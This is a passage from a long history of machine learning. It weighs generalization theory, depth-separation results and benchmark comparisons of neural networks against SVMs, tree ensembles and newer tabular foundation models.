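The margin argument was not a proof for SVMs themselves. Burges explained that the original version was flawed because it treated the margin as fixed in advance, when it depends on the training data. Others had repaired the flaw, but their bounds were even looser. Burges wrote that no theory guaranteed that a given family of SVMs would be accurate on a given problem.

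Burges also compared the VC bound, calculated from the margin, with the measured error, using 10,000 training digits and 60,000 test digits. The bound was about 100 times the error. It never fell below about 35%, although a program can get an error of only about 10% by always answering "no" when asked whether a digit is, say, a 7. Even so, the bound was lowest at almost the same kernel width as the test error, so it was useful for choosing that width. For most other digits, too, the width with the lowest bound was within a factor of two of the best.

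SVMs had one bound that came close to the real error. If you remove a training example that is not a support vector and train again, the boundary does not move, so the new SVM still classifies that example correctly. Only support vectors can be misclassified when left out, so the expected error is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. Cortes and Vapnik found that this bound was at most 3% for each of their two-class SVMs, whose actual errors were at most 1.5%. Neural networks had no bound this simple. But Burges had not yet found a use for the SVM bound, because the number of support vectors often fell while the error rose.

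Testing on new examples was a simpler way to get a guarantee, and it worked for any method. The larger zip code network made 102 mistakes on 2,007 digits that were not used to train it. By ordinary sampling theory, its true error rate on digits from the same source was between about 4% and 6%, with 95% confidence. That is far more precise than anything the VC bound gave for either method. Bounds could help people understand and design learning methods, but people did not need them to find out whether a particular network worked.

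Researchers openly discussed the mismatch between theory and results. In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman, writing after refereeing papers for NIPS, asked why heavily parameterized neural networks do not overfit and why backpropagation does not end in a poor local minimum. That year two Bell Labs researchers bet on whether theory would explain the success of large networks. Anyone who followed these discussions knew that the standard theory left out something important about networks.

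A partial answer arrived soon afterwards, in a result that Peter Bartlett presented at NIPS in 1996 and published in full in 1998. Bartlett, in *For valid generalization*, argued that how large the weights are can matter more than how many there are. Networks often did well with far fewer training examples than weights, and the VC bounds seemed loose. The new bound counts a training example as a success only if the network's output is on the correct side by at least a margin γ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

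test error ≤ share of training examples without that margin + √( (2/m)[d ln(50em/d) log₂(1250m) + ln(4/δ)] )

where m is the number of examples, e is about 2.718, and d is a version of the VC dimension that counts only clear-cut classifications. Bartlett showed that if the sizes of the weights entering each unit add up to no more than a fixed amount A, then d depends on A, γ, the number of layers and, weakly, the number of inputs. The number of hidden units makes no difference.

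This was essentially the same idea as the margin argument for SVMs, and it supported penalizing large weights and stopping training early, which people already did with networks. As a practical guarantee, it was no better than the VC bound. With 7,291 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root passes 1 when d reaches 15. But after Bartlett's result, nobody could fairly claim that theory explained why an SVM with millions of features might generalize but ruled out the same for a large network.

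Networks had another guarantee. Warren Sarle, who maintained a neural network FAQ, cited a 1996 proof that networks with one hidden layer approach the lowest possible error as data accumulate, if the number of hidden units grows at a suitable rate. The proof assumes a very slow training method that directly minimizes the number of errors, so it does not cover backpropagation.

A bound of 137% should not have changed a researcher's estimate of networks' chances at all, because the calculation gives the same number whether or not the network generalizes. Treating a high upper limit on the error as a sign that the error would be high was a mistake, and Leech and colleagues describe the belief that large networks must overfit as a misapplication of the theory. Burges's tutorial contained a counterexample, the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new item the label of the most similar training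 example. It has an infinite VC dimension and often works well.

The sceptics' better argument was that, without a theory to explain why networks succeeded on digits, nobody could say whether they would succeed on harder tasks, which would need more weights and might not come with more data. The poor results on larger images in the 1990s were consistent with this worry, which justified some caution about extrapolating from digits. Convexity was also a good reason to choose SVMs for a project that had to work. But neither argument was a strong reason to think that networks would still be behind once data and computers had improved.

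### What later theory did to the argument

When neural networks did become dominant, they violated the old rules by an even wider margin than earlier networks had. AlexNet had 60 million weights and was trained on less than a four-hundredth of the images that Widrow's rule required.

A simple experiment showed how badly the old explanation had failed. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2017) replaced the labels in standard sets of photographs with random ones, which a network could fit only by memorizing. Ordinary networks, trained in the usual way, fitted the random labels easily. According to the LessWrong essay *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, one network reached 95.2% accuracy on its randomly labelled ImageNet training images, and the fit was perfect on smaller photographs.

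A network trained on random labels can make almost no errors on the training data and still do no better than chance on new images. Any valid bound on its error on new images that depends only on the type of network and the training procedure has to allow for this case, so it is just as loose for real labels, where the network does well. An explanation of why networks generalize therefore has to involve the data as well. The same reasoning applies to SVMs, because Burges had proved in 1998 that an SVM with a narrow enough Gaussian kernel, one of the most common kernels, can fit any labels.

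The experiment also cast doubt on Bartlett's line of explanation, which researchers had recently revived. The LessWrong essay describes another test, on handwritten digits, in which preprocessing the images gave a linear model larger weights but a lower test error. Small weights may partly explain why networks generalize, but they can't be the whole explanation.

Experiments around 2018 also changed the understanding of overfitting. They showed that as a model grows, its test error often falls, rises to a peak near the point where the model is just large enough to fit every training example, and then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. This pattern is known as double descent. The traditional view included only the first fall and the rise, which it attributed to the model fitting noise. Someone in the 1990s who stopped enlarging a network when its test error rose could have missed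 the second fall.

In *Deep Learning Over-Parameterization*, Baldi (2024) attributes the old rule against having more parameters than examples to centuries of experience with shallow models such as linear regression, and uses mathematical examples to show that the rule fails for deep ones. A simple case is a stack of layers that only multiply and add. The stack can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't, so the extra weights need not add any flexibility. But depth can't fully explain why the rule fails, because double descent also appears in linear models built on random features and in collections of decision trees.

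Theorists have also found that a neural network with infinitely wide layers, trained from suitable random weights, behaves exactly like a kernel method, and its training problem becomes convex. But networks in this limit hardly change their features as they learn, so the result leaves out feature learning, the ability that had distinguished neural networks from SVMs.

There is still no complete explanation of why deep learning works. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that one is emerging, which they call "learning mechanics". Imbue, a company involved in the paper, concedes in its announcement of the same title (2026) that there is still "no unified framework for why training works". *Quick paper review*, a response on the AI Alignment Forum, considers the case that some theory will exist stronger than the case that it will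 be broad or useful, and notes that the research has so far produced little of practical value. Networks became the dominant method without the kind of theory that many researchers in the 1990s had wanted to see first.

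## Early theoretical arguments for deep networks

Supporters of neural networks had theoretical arguments of their own. By 2007, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had combined several of them into a case for networks with many layers, five years before such a network won the ImageNet competition. This gave researchers a reason to expect kernel methods to fall behind on harder tasks, though some of the arguments were much stronger than others.

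### One hidden layer is enough in principle

The best-known theorem about neural networks gave no reason to add layers. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied networks with a single hidden layer, whose output is

G(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ σ(yⱼ·x + θⱼ)

where x is the list of inputs, yⱼ and θⱼ are the weights and constant of hidden unit j, σ is an S-shaped curve, and αⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output. For any continuous function of inputs between 0 and 1, and any tolerance, some network of this kind stays within the tolerance everywhere. With one input it is easy to see why. A steep S-curve is almost a step, the difference between two steps is a bar, and enough narrow bars can trace any curve.

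Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved a similar result by a different method. They considered whether the successes of neural networks were due to "selective reporting and a fortuitous choice of problems", and concluded that this was not the case. They wrote that any failure must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or an input that does not determine the output.

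That list includes most of what sceptics worried about. Neither paper limited how many hidden units a network might need, and Cybenko strongly suspected that most problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms". An SVM with a Gaussian kernel can also approximate any continuous function, so the theorem did not favor networks over their main rival. If anything, the theorem made extra layers look unnecessary.

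### Parity and the cost of having few layers

Circuit theory addressed how many units a task needs. Its standard example is parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose a circuit with four inputs consists of AND gates that feed a single OR gate. Each AND gate has to check all four inputs, because if it ignored one, flipping that input would change the parity without changing the gate's output. So each AND gate outputs 1 for exactly one input pattern. Eight of the 16 patterns have an odd number of 1s, so the circuit needs eight AND gates and one OR gate.

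A deeper circuit can work in pairs. It takes three gates to check whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. The circuit does this for each pair of inputs and then for the two results, which also makes nine gates. With more inputs, the deeper circuit is far smaller:

| Inputs | AND gates feeding one OR gate | Tree of pairs | One hidden layer of threshold units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| 8 | 129 | 21 | 9 |
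| 20 | 524,289 | 57 | 21 |

Adding a fixed number of layers does not remove the problem. Håstad's *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits* proved that with k layers and n inputs, the number of gates needed for parity grows at least as fast as 2^(c·n^(1/(k−1))), where c is a positive constant. Håstad also found, for each k, functions that need few gates with k layers but exponentially many with k − 1.

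However, the last column of the table shows why these results were weak evidence about neural networks. A threshold unit, which switches on when its weighted sum is high enough, is more powerful than an AND or OR gate. In a network that computes parity, the first hidden unit can switch on when at least one input is 1, the second when at least two are, and so on. The output unit adds their signals with weights of +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on. If three inputs are 1, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and if two are, it is 1 − 1 = 0. So 20 hidden units and an output unit can compute the parity of 20 inputs, which takes half a million gates in the two-layer circuit. The difference is even clearer for majority, the function that checks whether most inputs are 1. Håstad's paper proves a similar exponential bound for majority, but a single threshold unit can compute it.

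Theorists knew about this gap. Håstad and Goldmann (1991), in *On the Power of Small-Depth Threshold Circuits*, wrote that the methods used for AND and OR gates did not seem to be enough for threshold units. Others had proved that two hidden layers of threshold units could need far fewer units than one. For greater depths, Håstad and Goldmann could prove an exponential advantage only for circuits without negative weights. They also noted that three layers of unrestricted threshold units can compute the functions in their proof with far fewer than exponentially many units, even though those functions are hard for AND and OR gates with one layer too few. In 1991, theory therefore offered some support for adding a second hidden layer but almost none for adding many more.

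### The argument against local kernels

A more direct challenge to SVMs came in 2005. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005), in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines*, a technical report, and then in a conference paper, *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, examined kernels that only count nearby examples as similar. The most popular was the Gaussian kernel,

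K(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/σ²)

which is close to 1 when u and v are nearly the same and close to 0 when they are much further apart than the width σ. An SVM with a narrow Gaussian kernel classifies a new item by the training examples around it. If the right answer changes often from place to place, it needs examples in every place.

They made this precise by considering straight lines through the space of inputs. Along any such line, each support vector contributes a bell curve, and a weighted sum of k bell curves plus a constant can cross zero at most 2k times. So if the classification has to change 2k times along some line, the SVM needs at least k support vectors. For example, a wavy boundary that crosses a line 19 times needs at least ten support vectors, even though a short formula containing a sine describes the whole boundary.

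The result is much worse for parity. With d inputs, a Gaussian SVM needs at least 2^(d−1) support vectors, or half of all possible patterns. That is eight for four inputs and 524,288 for 20. The SVM has to memorize the function because a pattern's nearest neighbours, which differ from it in one input, all have the opposite parity.

But the same paper reports that d + 1 Gaussians are enough if their centers don't have to be training examples, so letting the program adjust a single layer of features removes the exponential growth. *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, 2006) reports that the number of adjustable values needed to compute the parity of d inputs grows like 2^d for a Gaussian SVM, like d² for a network with one hidden layer, and like d for a network with about log₂ d layers. For 20 inputs, ignoring constants, that is about a million, 400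 and 20, so most of the reduction comes from learning features and much less from adding layers.

The theorems also did not cover SVMs with non-local kernels, such as the polynomial kernels in Cortes and Vapnik's digit classifiers. And critics could say that parity is a toy problem. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux expected this objection and replied that parity can be extended to a smooth function of continuous inputs, so the difficulty is not limited to binary inputs. This is true, but it does not show that recognizing a face or a word resembles parity. They also acknowledged that the difficulty depends on the number of ways in which real data vary, which can be far smaller than the number of inputs.

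### Bengio and LeCun's case for depth

Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, tried to connect these theorems to real images. They pointed out that a capital U shares more pixels with an O in the same position than with another U a few pixels to the side. As a W moves across an image, a pixel in the lower half turns from white to black and back four times. Even a simple change of position can therefore make the correct answer vary rapidly as a function of the pixels, and local kernels need many examples to learn such functions. Bengio and LeCun called kernel methods "little more than souped-up template matchers".

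Another example involved an image containing two small shapes, each of which can appear in any of D positions. A kernel method needs a template for every combination, or D², while a network with small local detectors needs only 2D. With 1,000 positions, that is a million templates or 2,000 detectors. As Bengio and LeCun noted, a network with one layer of such detectors already gets this benefit, so the example is a good argument for the filters in a convolutional network but not for stacking them.

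They argued for stacking layers because deep networks can reuse intermediate results. The product (a + b)(c + d)(e + f) contains six letters, but multiplying it out gives eight terms of three letters each. Multiplying out 20 such brackets would give more than a million terms. A deep network can keep a function in its factored form, while a shallow one may have to expand it. From Håstad's theorem they concluded that most functions with a compact deep form would need a very large shallow one. That conclusion was too broad, because Håstad's proof covered only particular functions and circuits made of AND and OR gates.

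Bengio and LeCun also made a practical argument. People usually applied an SVM to a new problem by designing good features for it. Bengio and LeCun called this strategy "defeatism", although they admitted that it often produced quick results from small amounts of labelled data. They objected that nobody could keep designing features for thousands of kinds of objects and every type of text. This forecast about how much human labour the strategy would need described the later contest on ImageNet better than the parity argument did.

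They supported the case with experiments on NORB, a set of photographs of 50 toys in five categories, such as animals and trucks. The programs trained on 25 of the toys and then classified the other 25. The harder version varied the toys' position, size and lighting, placed them in front of cluttered backgrounds, and added a sixth category for images without a toy.

| Method | Error, plain background | Error, cluttered background |
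|---|---|---|
| SVM with Gaussian kernel on raw pixels | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Convolutional network | 6.0% | 7.2% |
| SVM on features learned by the network | 5.9% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicted, the gap was large on cluttered images, because most of the pixels the SVM compared belonged to the background. The last row shows that the SVM classified images well once it had good features. But the comparison left out the method most vision researchers would have used, an SVM with hand-designed features. LeCun had also helped create the dataset, which was designed to exclude color and texture as clues. The result was strong evidence against using Gaussian kernels on raw pixels, but much weaker evidence against SVMs as people actually used them.

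### Training deep networks before and after 2006

All the theorems concerned what a network can represent with the right weights, not whether it can learn those weights from examples. The evidence about learning was against depth. Bengio and LeCun acknowledged that, until shortly before they wrote, studies had often found deep networks no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and frequently worse. Vanishing gradients and poor local minima were two possible explanations. Convolutional networks with five to seven layers were an exception. Bengio and LeCun had no definite explanation for this, but suspected that having fewer connections and shared weights helped. A sceptic could reasonably reply that the exception depended on a design made for images.

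In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee Whye Teh introduced a way to train deep networks without that special design. The method, called pretraining, builds the network one layer at a time:

1. Train the first layer on the inputs alone, without labels, so that its outputs keep enough information to reconstruct the inputs.
2. Treat those outputs as new data and train the second layer on them in the same way. Repeat for each further layer.
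3. Add an output layer and train the whole network on labelled examples with ordinary backpropagation.

The only difference from earlier practice is that backpropagation starts from weights that already capture some structure in the data, instead of random weights.

On the MNIST digits, a pretrained network had an error rate of 0.95%, compared with 1.4% for a Gaussian SVM and 1.53% for an ordinary network with two hidden layers. None of the three used information about the layout of the image. The test set has 10,000 digits, so the pretrained network made 95 mistakes and the SVM 140, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. To find out why pretraining worked, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues tried a different method of training each layer. They got similar results, so the benefit did not depend on the details of Hinton's model. Pretrained networks also did better than networks of the same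 design that started from random weights. Using the labels to train each layer in turn gave worse results, probably because each layer discarded information that later layers could have used.

This was good evidence that deep networks were not inherently untrainable, which had been the most damaging objection, but weaker evidence that they were the best method. Simard and colleagues had already reached an error of 0.70% in 2003 with a single hidden layer and no pretraining, by adding distorted copies of the training digits. Those copies used knowledge about images, but they reduced the error more than pretraining did. For convolutional networks trained on distorted digits, pretraining lowered the error from 0.49% to 0.39%. That was a record, but the difference was only ten digits, which could easily be chance.

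In 2012 George Dahl and colleagues reported that pretrained deep networks reduced errors by 16% to 23% on a more practical task, recognizing recordings of spoken searches for businesses. By then, researchers using graphics processors were finding that pretraining was often unnecessary, and its main effect may have been to persuade more people to try deep networks.

### What later theory confirmed

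Starting in 2016, theorists proved for realistic neural networks what Håstad had proved for AND and OR gates. Matus Telgarsky's construction starts with a tent-shaped function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Two units can compute it with the now standard activation function, which outputs zero for negative sums and the sum itself for positive ones. Applying the tent to its own output gives two tents, and each further layer doubles the number. Twenty layers, with 40 units in total, produce a zigzag with 2²⁰, or about a million, straight pieces. A network with one hidden layer gains at most one piece per unit, so it needs about a million units to compute the same zigzag. Telgarsky showed that networks with a moderate number of layers also need exponentially many units even to approximate the zigzags of sufficiently deeper networks.

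In the same year, Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir found a function that a small network with two hidden layers can compute, but that a network with one hidden layer can approximate well only if its size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. So Bengio and LeCun were right that a deeper network can need far fewer units, though the theorems they cited did not prove this for neural networks.

The objection about learning still held. One example is the task of learning the parity of an unknown subset of the inputs. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all input patterns, so the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is correct. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that gradient training therefore fails when there are many inputs, even if the network can represent the answer. Two years later Eran Malach and Shalev-Shwartz studied fractal patterns that deep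 networks can represent far more efficiently than shallow ones. When nearly all the information was in the finest details, so that a shallow network could hardly beat chance, gradient training of a deep network also failed. The functions for which depth seems most valuable can therefore be the ones that deep networks are least able to learn.

Later work strengthened the argument for local filters. Theorists have proved that convolutional networks can efficiently learn some functions that depend only on a few neighbouring inputs, while ordinary fully connected networks cannot. But no theorem shows that recognizing photographs requires many layers. The evidence for that still comes from training networks of different depths and comparing their errors.

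## Large comparisons of learning methods on standard datasets

Researchers in 2000 could not predict from theory which method would make the fewest errors on a new problem, so several groups ran many methods on the same datasets and counted the errors on examples they had kept out of training. Most of the datasets were tables, with a row for each case, such as a loan applicant, and a column for each attribute, such as income.

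The European Statlog project ran the first large comparison in the early 1990s. Lim, Loh and Shih (2000), in *A Comparison of Prediction Accuracy, Complexity, and Training Time*, tested more methods, most of them decision trees. Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006), in *An Empirical Comparison of Supervised Learning Algorithms*, complained that nobody had carried out a comprehensive evaluation since Statlog, and included SVMs and other newer methods. Caruana, Karampatziakis and Yessenalina (2008), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Supervised Learning in High Dimensions*, moved on to data with far more attributes. The largest comparison came from Fernández-Delgado and colleagues (2014), in *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?*

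| Comparison | Methods | Datasets | Best method | Place of neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statlog | 23 | 22 | Varied by dataset | Backpropagation in the top five on 4 datasets, never above third |
| Lim and colleagues | 33 | 32 | A statistical method, POLYCLASS | Outside the top two; no backpropagation network tested |
| Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil | 10 | 11 | Boosted trees | Fifth |
| Caruana and colleagues | 10 | 11 | Random forests | Second, in a statistical tie with two other methods |
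| Fernández-Delgado and colleagues | 179 | 121 | Random forests | Third of 17 families |

A decision tree classifies a case by applying a series of tests to single attributes, such as whether an applicant's income exceeds a certain level. The methods that did best from 2006 onward combine many trees. Random forests and bagged trees average the predictions of trees grown from random samples of the data, while boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

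### Before SVMs joined the comparisons

Statlog's counts for backpropagation look poor, but some other methods that the project classed as neural networks did better. A network of bell-shaped units came first on a DNA dataset. DIPOL92, which fits straight boundaries between classes, was in the top five on 12 datasets, more than any other method. Statistical methods came first on 15 datasets, while decision trees and similar rule-learning methods came first on six.

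Despite these counts, the Statlog team concluded that carefully trained networks were the most accurate method, or close to it, on nearly every problem. The main exceptions were problems where some mistakes cost more than others. On a set of German credit applications, the backpropagation network's decisions had an average cost of 0.772, compared with 0.700 for giving every applicant the same answer. The team also found networks laborious to set up and hard to diagnose when they failed. It was sensible for a bank choosing how to score loans to ask, as the team did, whether networks offered enough advantage over older methods to justify the effort.

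*StatLog* (King, Feng and Sutherland, 1995) compared methods on 12 datasets and found that the best one depended critically on the data. Decision trees and similar methods tended to do well when the attributes had very uneven distributions or many of them were categories rather than quantities. The rankings were also less exact than they looked. According to Nicolaus Copernicus University's *Datasets used for classification*, an online collection of results, even Statlog often gave a single error rate with no measure of uncertainty, although most methods' results can change by several percentage points when the data are divided differently.

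Lim and colleagues did test for statistical significance, and could not distinguish their top-ranked method from 20 of the other 32. They included two neural networks, one made of units with bell-shaped responses and one that compares each case with a set of learned typical cases. Neither was the kind that had read cheques, so the study provides no evidence about that kind.

Neither study included SVMs. There seems to have been no broad comparison of SVMs with backpropagation networks by about 2000, when the consensus against networks was firm. In 2003, Meyer, Leisch and Hornik remarked in *The support vector machine under test* that people rarely benchmarked SVMs against other methods, and found that SVMs mostly did well but other methods were very competitive. Researchers who switched to SVMs in the late 1990s were not following a ranking from a large benchmark, though they may have had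 good reasons, such as convexity or results on particular tasks.

### Networks and SVMs side by side

Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil compared ten methods on eleven yes-or-no problems, using eight measures of performance. Some of these measures reward accurate probabilities as well as correct answers. If a method's probabilities are well calibrated, then, for example, about 70% of the cases to which it gives a 70% probability of being positive turn out to be positive. SVMs do not produce probabilities directly, so the study also tested every method after fitting a curve to convert its outputs into calibrated probabilities.

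*An Empirical Comparison of Supervised Learning Algorithms* ranked calibrated boosted trees first overall, followed by random forests, bagged trees, calibrated SVMs and uncalibrated neural networks. The order varied a great deal from problem to problem, and even the best methods sometimes did badly.

The fact that networks' predicted probabilities were not corrected was partly a point in their favor. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) had found that networks were well calibrated without correction. Boosted trees, random forests and SVMs gave the best probabilities, but only after correction. The researchers had also taken some care with tuning. At an early stage of the work, which they presented at a meteorology conference (Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2005), they tried about 2,000 models on each of seven problems.

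SVMs thus ranked one place above neural networks, and both ranked below three ways of combining trees. If the ranking was a reason to abandon networks, it was nearly as good a reason to abandon SVMs. In the summary of a talk, *Which Supervised Learning Method Works Best for What*, Rich Caruana asked whether SVMs had replaced neural networks or whether each was best for a different kind of prediction, and reported that no method was best at everything.

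In the 2008 study, networks scored slightly higher than SVMs. Caruana and colleagues divided each method's score on a problem by the median score, so that 1 meant typical performance. Random forests averaged 1.0102, networks 1.0039, and boosted trees and SVMs 1.0031 each. To see how much this depended on the choice of problems, they ranked the methods again 20,000 times, each time on eleven problems drawn at random from the original eleven, allowing repeats. Random forests came first in 73% of the draws and networks in only 5%, but networks were in the top four in 78%, more often than either boosted trees or SVMs. Networks came third, fourth and fifth on the three separate measures of performance, but second overall because they did fairly well on all of them.

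### Whether more attributes helped networks

The problems in the 2008 study had between 761 and 685,569 attributes, so its results can show whether networks did relatively better as the number of attributes grew. Averaging the published scores over the five problems with the fewest attributes and the five with the most gives these positions among the ten methods:

| Method | Fewest attributes (761 to 1,344) | Most attributes (20,958 to 685,569) |
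|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1st | 6th |
| Bagged trees | 2nd | 8th |
| Random forests | 3rd | 2nd |
| Neural networks | 4th | 4th |
| SVMs | 5th | 1st |
| Logistic regression | 8th | 3rd |

Networks kept the same rank across the groups, while the methods ranked around them changed. The exact ranks are uncertain because each group had only five problems, but they don't suggest that networks had a special advantage on problems with many attributes. If anything, a researcher in 2008 could have taken them as a reason to use SVMs.

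However, the problems with the most attributes were unlike photographs. In three of them, the attributes mostly recorded words in a text. In the other two, they recorded who wrote a scientific paper or who worked on a film. The word "refinance" is a useful clue to whether an email is spam, whereas a single pixel is almost no help in telling what a photograph shows. A method can add up many clues like "refinance" without first learning any features. This explains why logistic regression, which learns just one weight per attribute, did so well.

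### Handwritten digits

MNIST did use raw pixels, and the best networks and the best SVMs had similar error rates on it. In *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines*, DeCoste and Schölkopf (2002) reported an error rate of 0.56%. They trained an SVM, added copies of its support vectors shifted by a pixel or two, and trained it again. The following year Simard and colleagues reached 0.4% with a convolutional network, which they also trained on distorted copies of the digits. On the 10,000 test digits, the SVM made 56 mistakes and the network made 40, too small a difference to settle which method was better.

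Recognising digits was the networks' most famous success. If a general-purpose method could almost match them simply by adding shifted copies of the digits, sceptics could reasonably conclude that this success no longer needed a special explanation. Using the copies did require knowing that moving a digit doesn't change its meaning, but so did designing a convolutional network.

The weakness in this argument is that both methods made very few errors, so the test could not show which would do better on a harder one. The gap between them was far larger on Bengio and LeCun's cluttered photographs of toys, although the SVM there had no hand-designed features.

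The large comparisons also tested little of what networks could do. One of the 2008 problems was MNIST with the ten digits reduced to two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. On the usual 10,000 test images, the network got 2.7% wrong, the SVM 3.0% and the nearest-neighbour method 2.0%. That network had one small hidden layer and no information about which pixels were neighbours. The comparison left out Simard's network from five years earlier and DeCoste and Schölkopf's SVM, both of which identified individual digits. Such a program puts a digit in the wrong group only if it misreads the digit, so Simard's network would have got at most 0.4% wrong and DeCoste and Schölkopf's SVM at most 0.56%.

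### Forecasting and the M3 competition

Networks were less successful in forecasting, which means continuing a series of numbers such as monthly sales. *Neural Network Models for Time Series Forecasts* (1996) compared networks with six statistical methods on series from a forecasting competition of the early 1980s. In this comparison, though, networks did significantly better than the statistical methods on the monthly and quarterly series.

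The third competition in that line, M3, was a tougher test because participants submitted their own forecasts. It used 3,003 series. The organizers particularly wanted neural network researchers to take part, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page. Only one entry used a neural network, and it was not among the leaders in the results that Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon published in *The M3-competition* (2000). The most accurate method overall was Theta. Hyndman and Billah showed in *Unmasking the Theta Method* (2003) that it amounted to a weighted average of past values, with more weight on recent ones, plus a steady drift.

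One entry is a small sample of what network researchers could do, but the result was real evidence that networks were not good at everything. Almost two decades later, Makridakis and others tried a range of machine learning methods on 1,045 of the monthly series, and simple statistical methods still did better.

The shortness of the series largely explains this. Some of M3's yearly series had only 14 values, and the usual practice was to train a separate network on each series. A network given so few examples has little chance to learn anything that a simple average misses. In 2018 Slawek Smyl of Uber won the next competition, M4, by combining a statistical method with a neural network that learned from many series at once. Entries that used only machine learning did poorly in M4 too.

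### What the comparisons could and could not test

Most of the benchmark datasets suited methods that use ready-made attributes. A doctor or bank had already chosen what to measure, usually things known to matter, so a network's ability to learn features was of little use.

Even images were often reduced before the methods were applied to them. One of Statlog's two datasets of digits described each digit by 16 numbers, one for each block of a 4 by 4 grid. This would have left very little stroke detail for a convolutional network to use. On Statlog's satellite images, the nearest-neighbour method got 9.4% wrong and the backpropagation network 13.9%. The Statlog team concluded that nearest neighbours gave the best results on image data, which was accurate for the small, preprocessed images they had tested.

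The datasets were also small, sometimes on purpose. Caruana and colleagues criticized the 2006 study for training on only 5,000 examples per problem, when one of the problems had more than 500,000 available. The 2006 study's datasets had about 50 attributes on average and never more than 200. The 2008 study used all the training data available for each problem, up to 120,000 examples, but it did not test whether still larger datasets would have helped networks more than other methods.

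The networks tested in 2008 were also small, with 8, 16 or 32 hidden units. Some methods took days or weeks to run with a single setting, so Caruana and colleagues could try fewer settings for slow methods than for fast ones. They also left out momentum, a common way to speed up network training, because it would have required updating every weight at every step, even those whose inputs were zero. They defended the unequal tuning as realistic, since a person with a deadline may prefer a weaker method that is easy to tune. That defence holds for someone choosing a method to use next month, but the unequal tuning matters more if the question is how good networks could become with faster computers.

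A researcher in 2006 could therefore learn from these studies that small networks were seldom the best choice for an ordinary table of data, but could learn much less about large networks trained on raw images or sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth place like the one in 2006 was 40% likely if networks were going to become the dominant method and 60% likely if they were not. A researcher who had given networks a 12% chance of becoming dominant should then have lowered it to about 8%. Poor results from a large, well-tuned network on raw photographs would have deserved far more weight.

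The studies also gave researchers little reason to think networks were uniquely disappointing. Networks were fairly close to the leaders in 2006 and 2008, and no method was best on every problem. A researcher who had read only these comparisons would probably have called networks good but inconvenient. Many machine learning researchers at the time had a lower opinion of them.

### The same kind of data after 2012

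The benchmarks were a poor guide to networks' general prospects, because networks did not rise sharply in the rankings even after they took over image recognition. Two years after AlexNet, Fernández-Delgado and colleagues still ranked networks third, behind random forests and SVMs, although five of the 20 best individual methods were networks. Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey (2016) argued in *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?* that this study had flaws, including a lack of test data kept separate from tuning. They also pointed out that, by the study's own statistical tests, random forests were not significantly more accurate than SVMs or networks. The order of the top three was therefore uncertain, but networks clearly had no lead on this kind of data.

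Later researchers tested modern networks on nearly the same datasets. *Self-Normalizing Neural Networks* (Klambauer et al., 2017) tested a new activation function designed to keep signals stable through many layers. Random forests and SVMs still did better on the 75 datasets with no more than about 1,000 examples, but the new networks did best on the 46 larger ones. *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets* (Olson, Wyner and Berk, 2018) trained networks with ten hidden layers on 116 of the datasets. These networks had hundreds of weights for every training example, yet they did about as well as random forests and did not overfit badly.

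These reruns suggest that the earlier comparisons somewhat underestimated networks, partly because researchers did not yet know how to train deep ones. But they also show that the earlier rankings were not simply a mistake, since networks had no clear advantage on small tables even with modern training methods and much faster computers.

Boosted trees kept their lead on tables for many years. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, compared the two approaches on 45 datasets with around 10,000 training examples and found that trees were still better. They traced this to several differences:

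- Adding useless columns hurt ordinary networks more than it hurt trees.
- Trees deal with one column at a time, which helps when each column has its own meaning. When the researchers replaced the columns with mixtures of columns, trees lost their advantage.
- Trees fit abrupt changes more easily, whereas networks tend to learn smooth functions.

All three differences also apply to the datasets of the 1990s and 2000s, and none of them gives trees an advantage on photographs. Trees did not always beat networks on tabular data, though. *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh et al., 2023) tested 19 methods on 176 datasets and found that the difference in performance between the two was often negligible. On many datasets, light tuning of a boosted-tree model mattered more than the choice between trees and networks.

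Networks finally took the lead on small tables by learning from other tables first. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) described such a network, TabPFN, in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. It works like this:

1. A program generates millions of artificial tables, each with its own random rules linking the columns.
2. The network trains on these tables. For each one, it sees some rows with their answers and has to predict the answers for the others.
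3. Given a real table, the network reads the labelled rows together with the new ones and predicts the missing answers directly. Its weights do not change.

On tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest older methods tuned for four hours. TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, handles up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. In 2026 Qu and colleagues presented another pretrained network, TabICLv2, which did better still on public benchmarks without tuning. Boosted trees remain a strong choice for very large tables.

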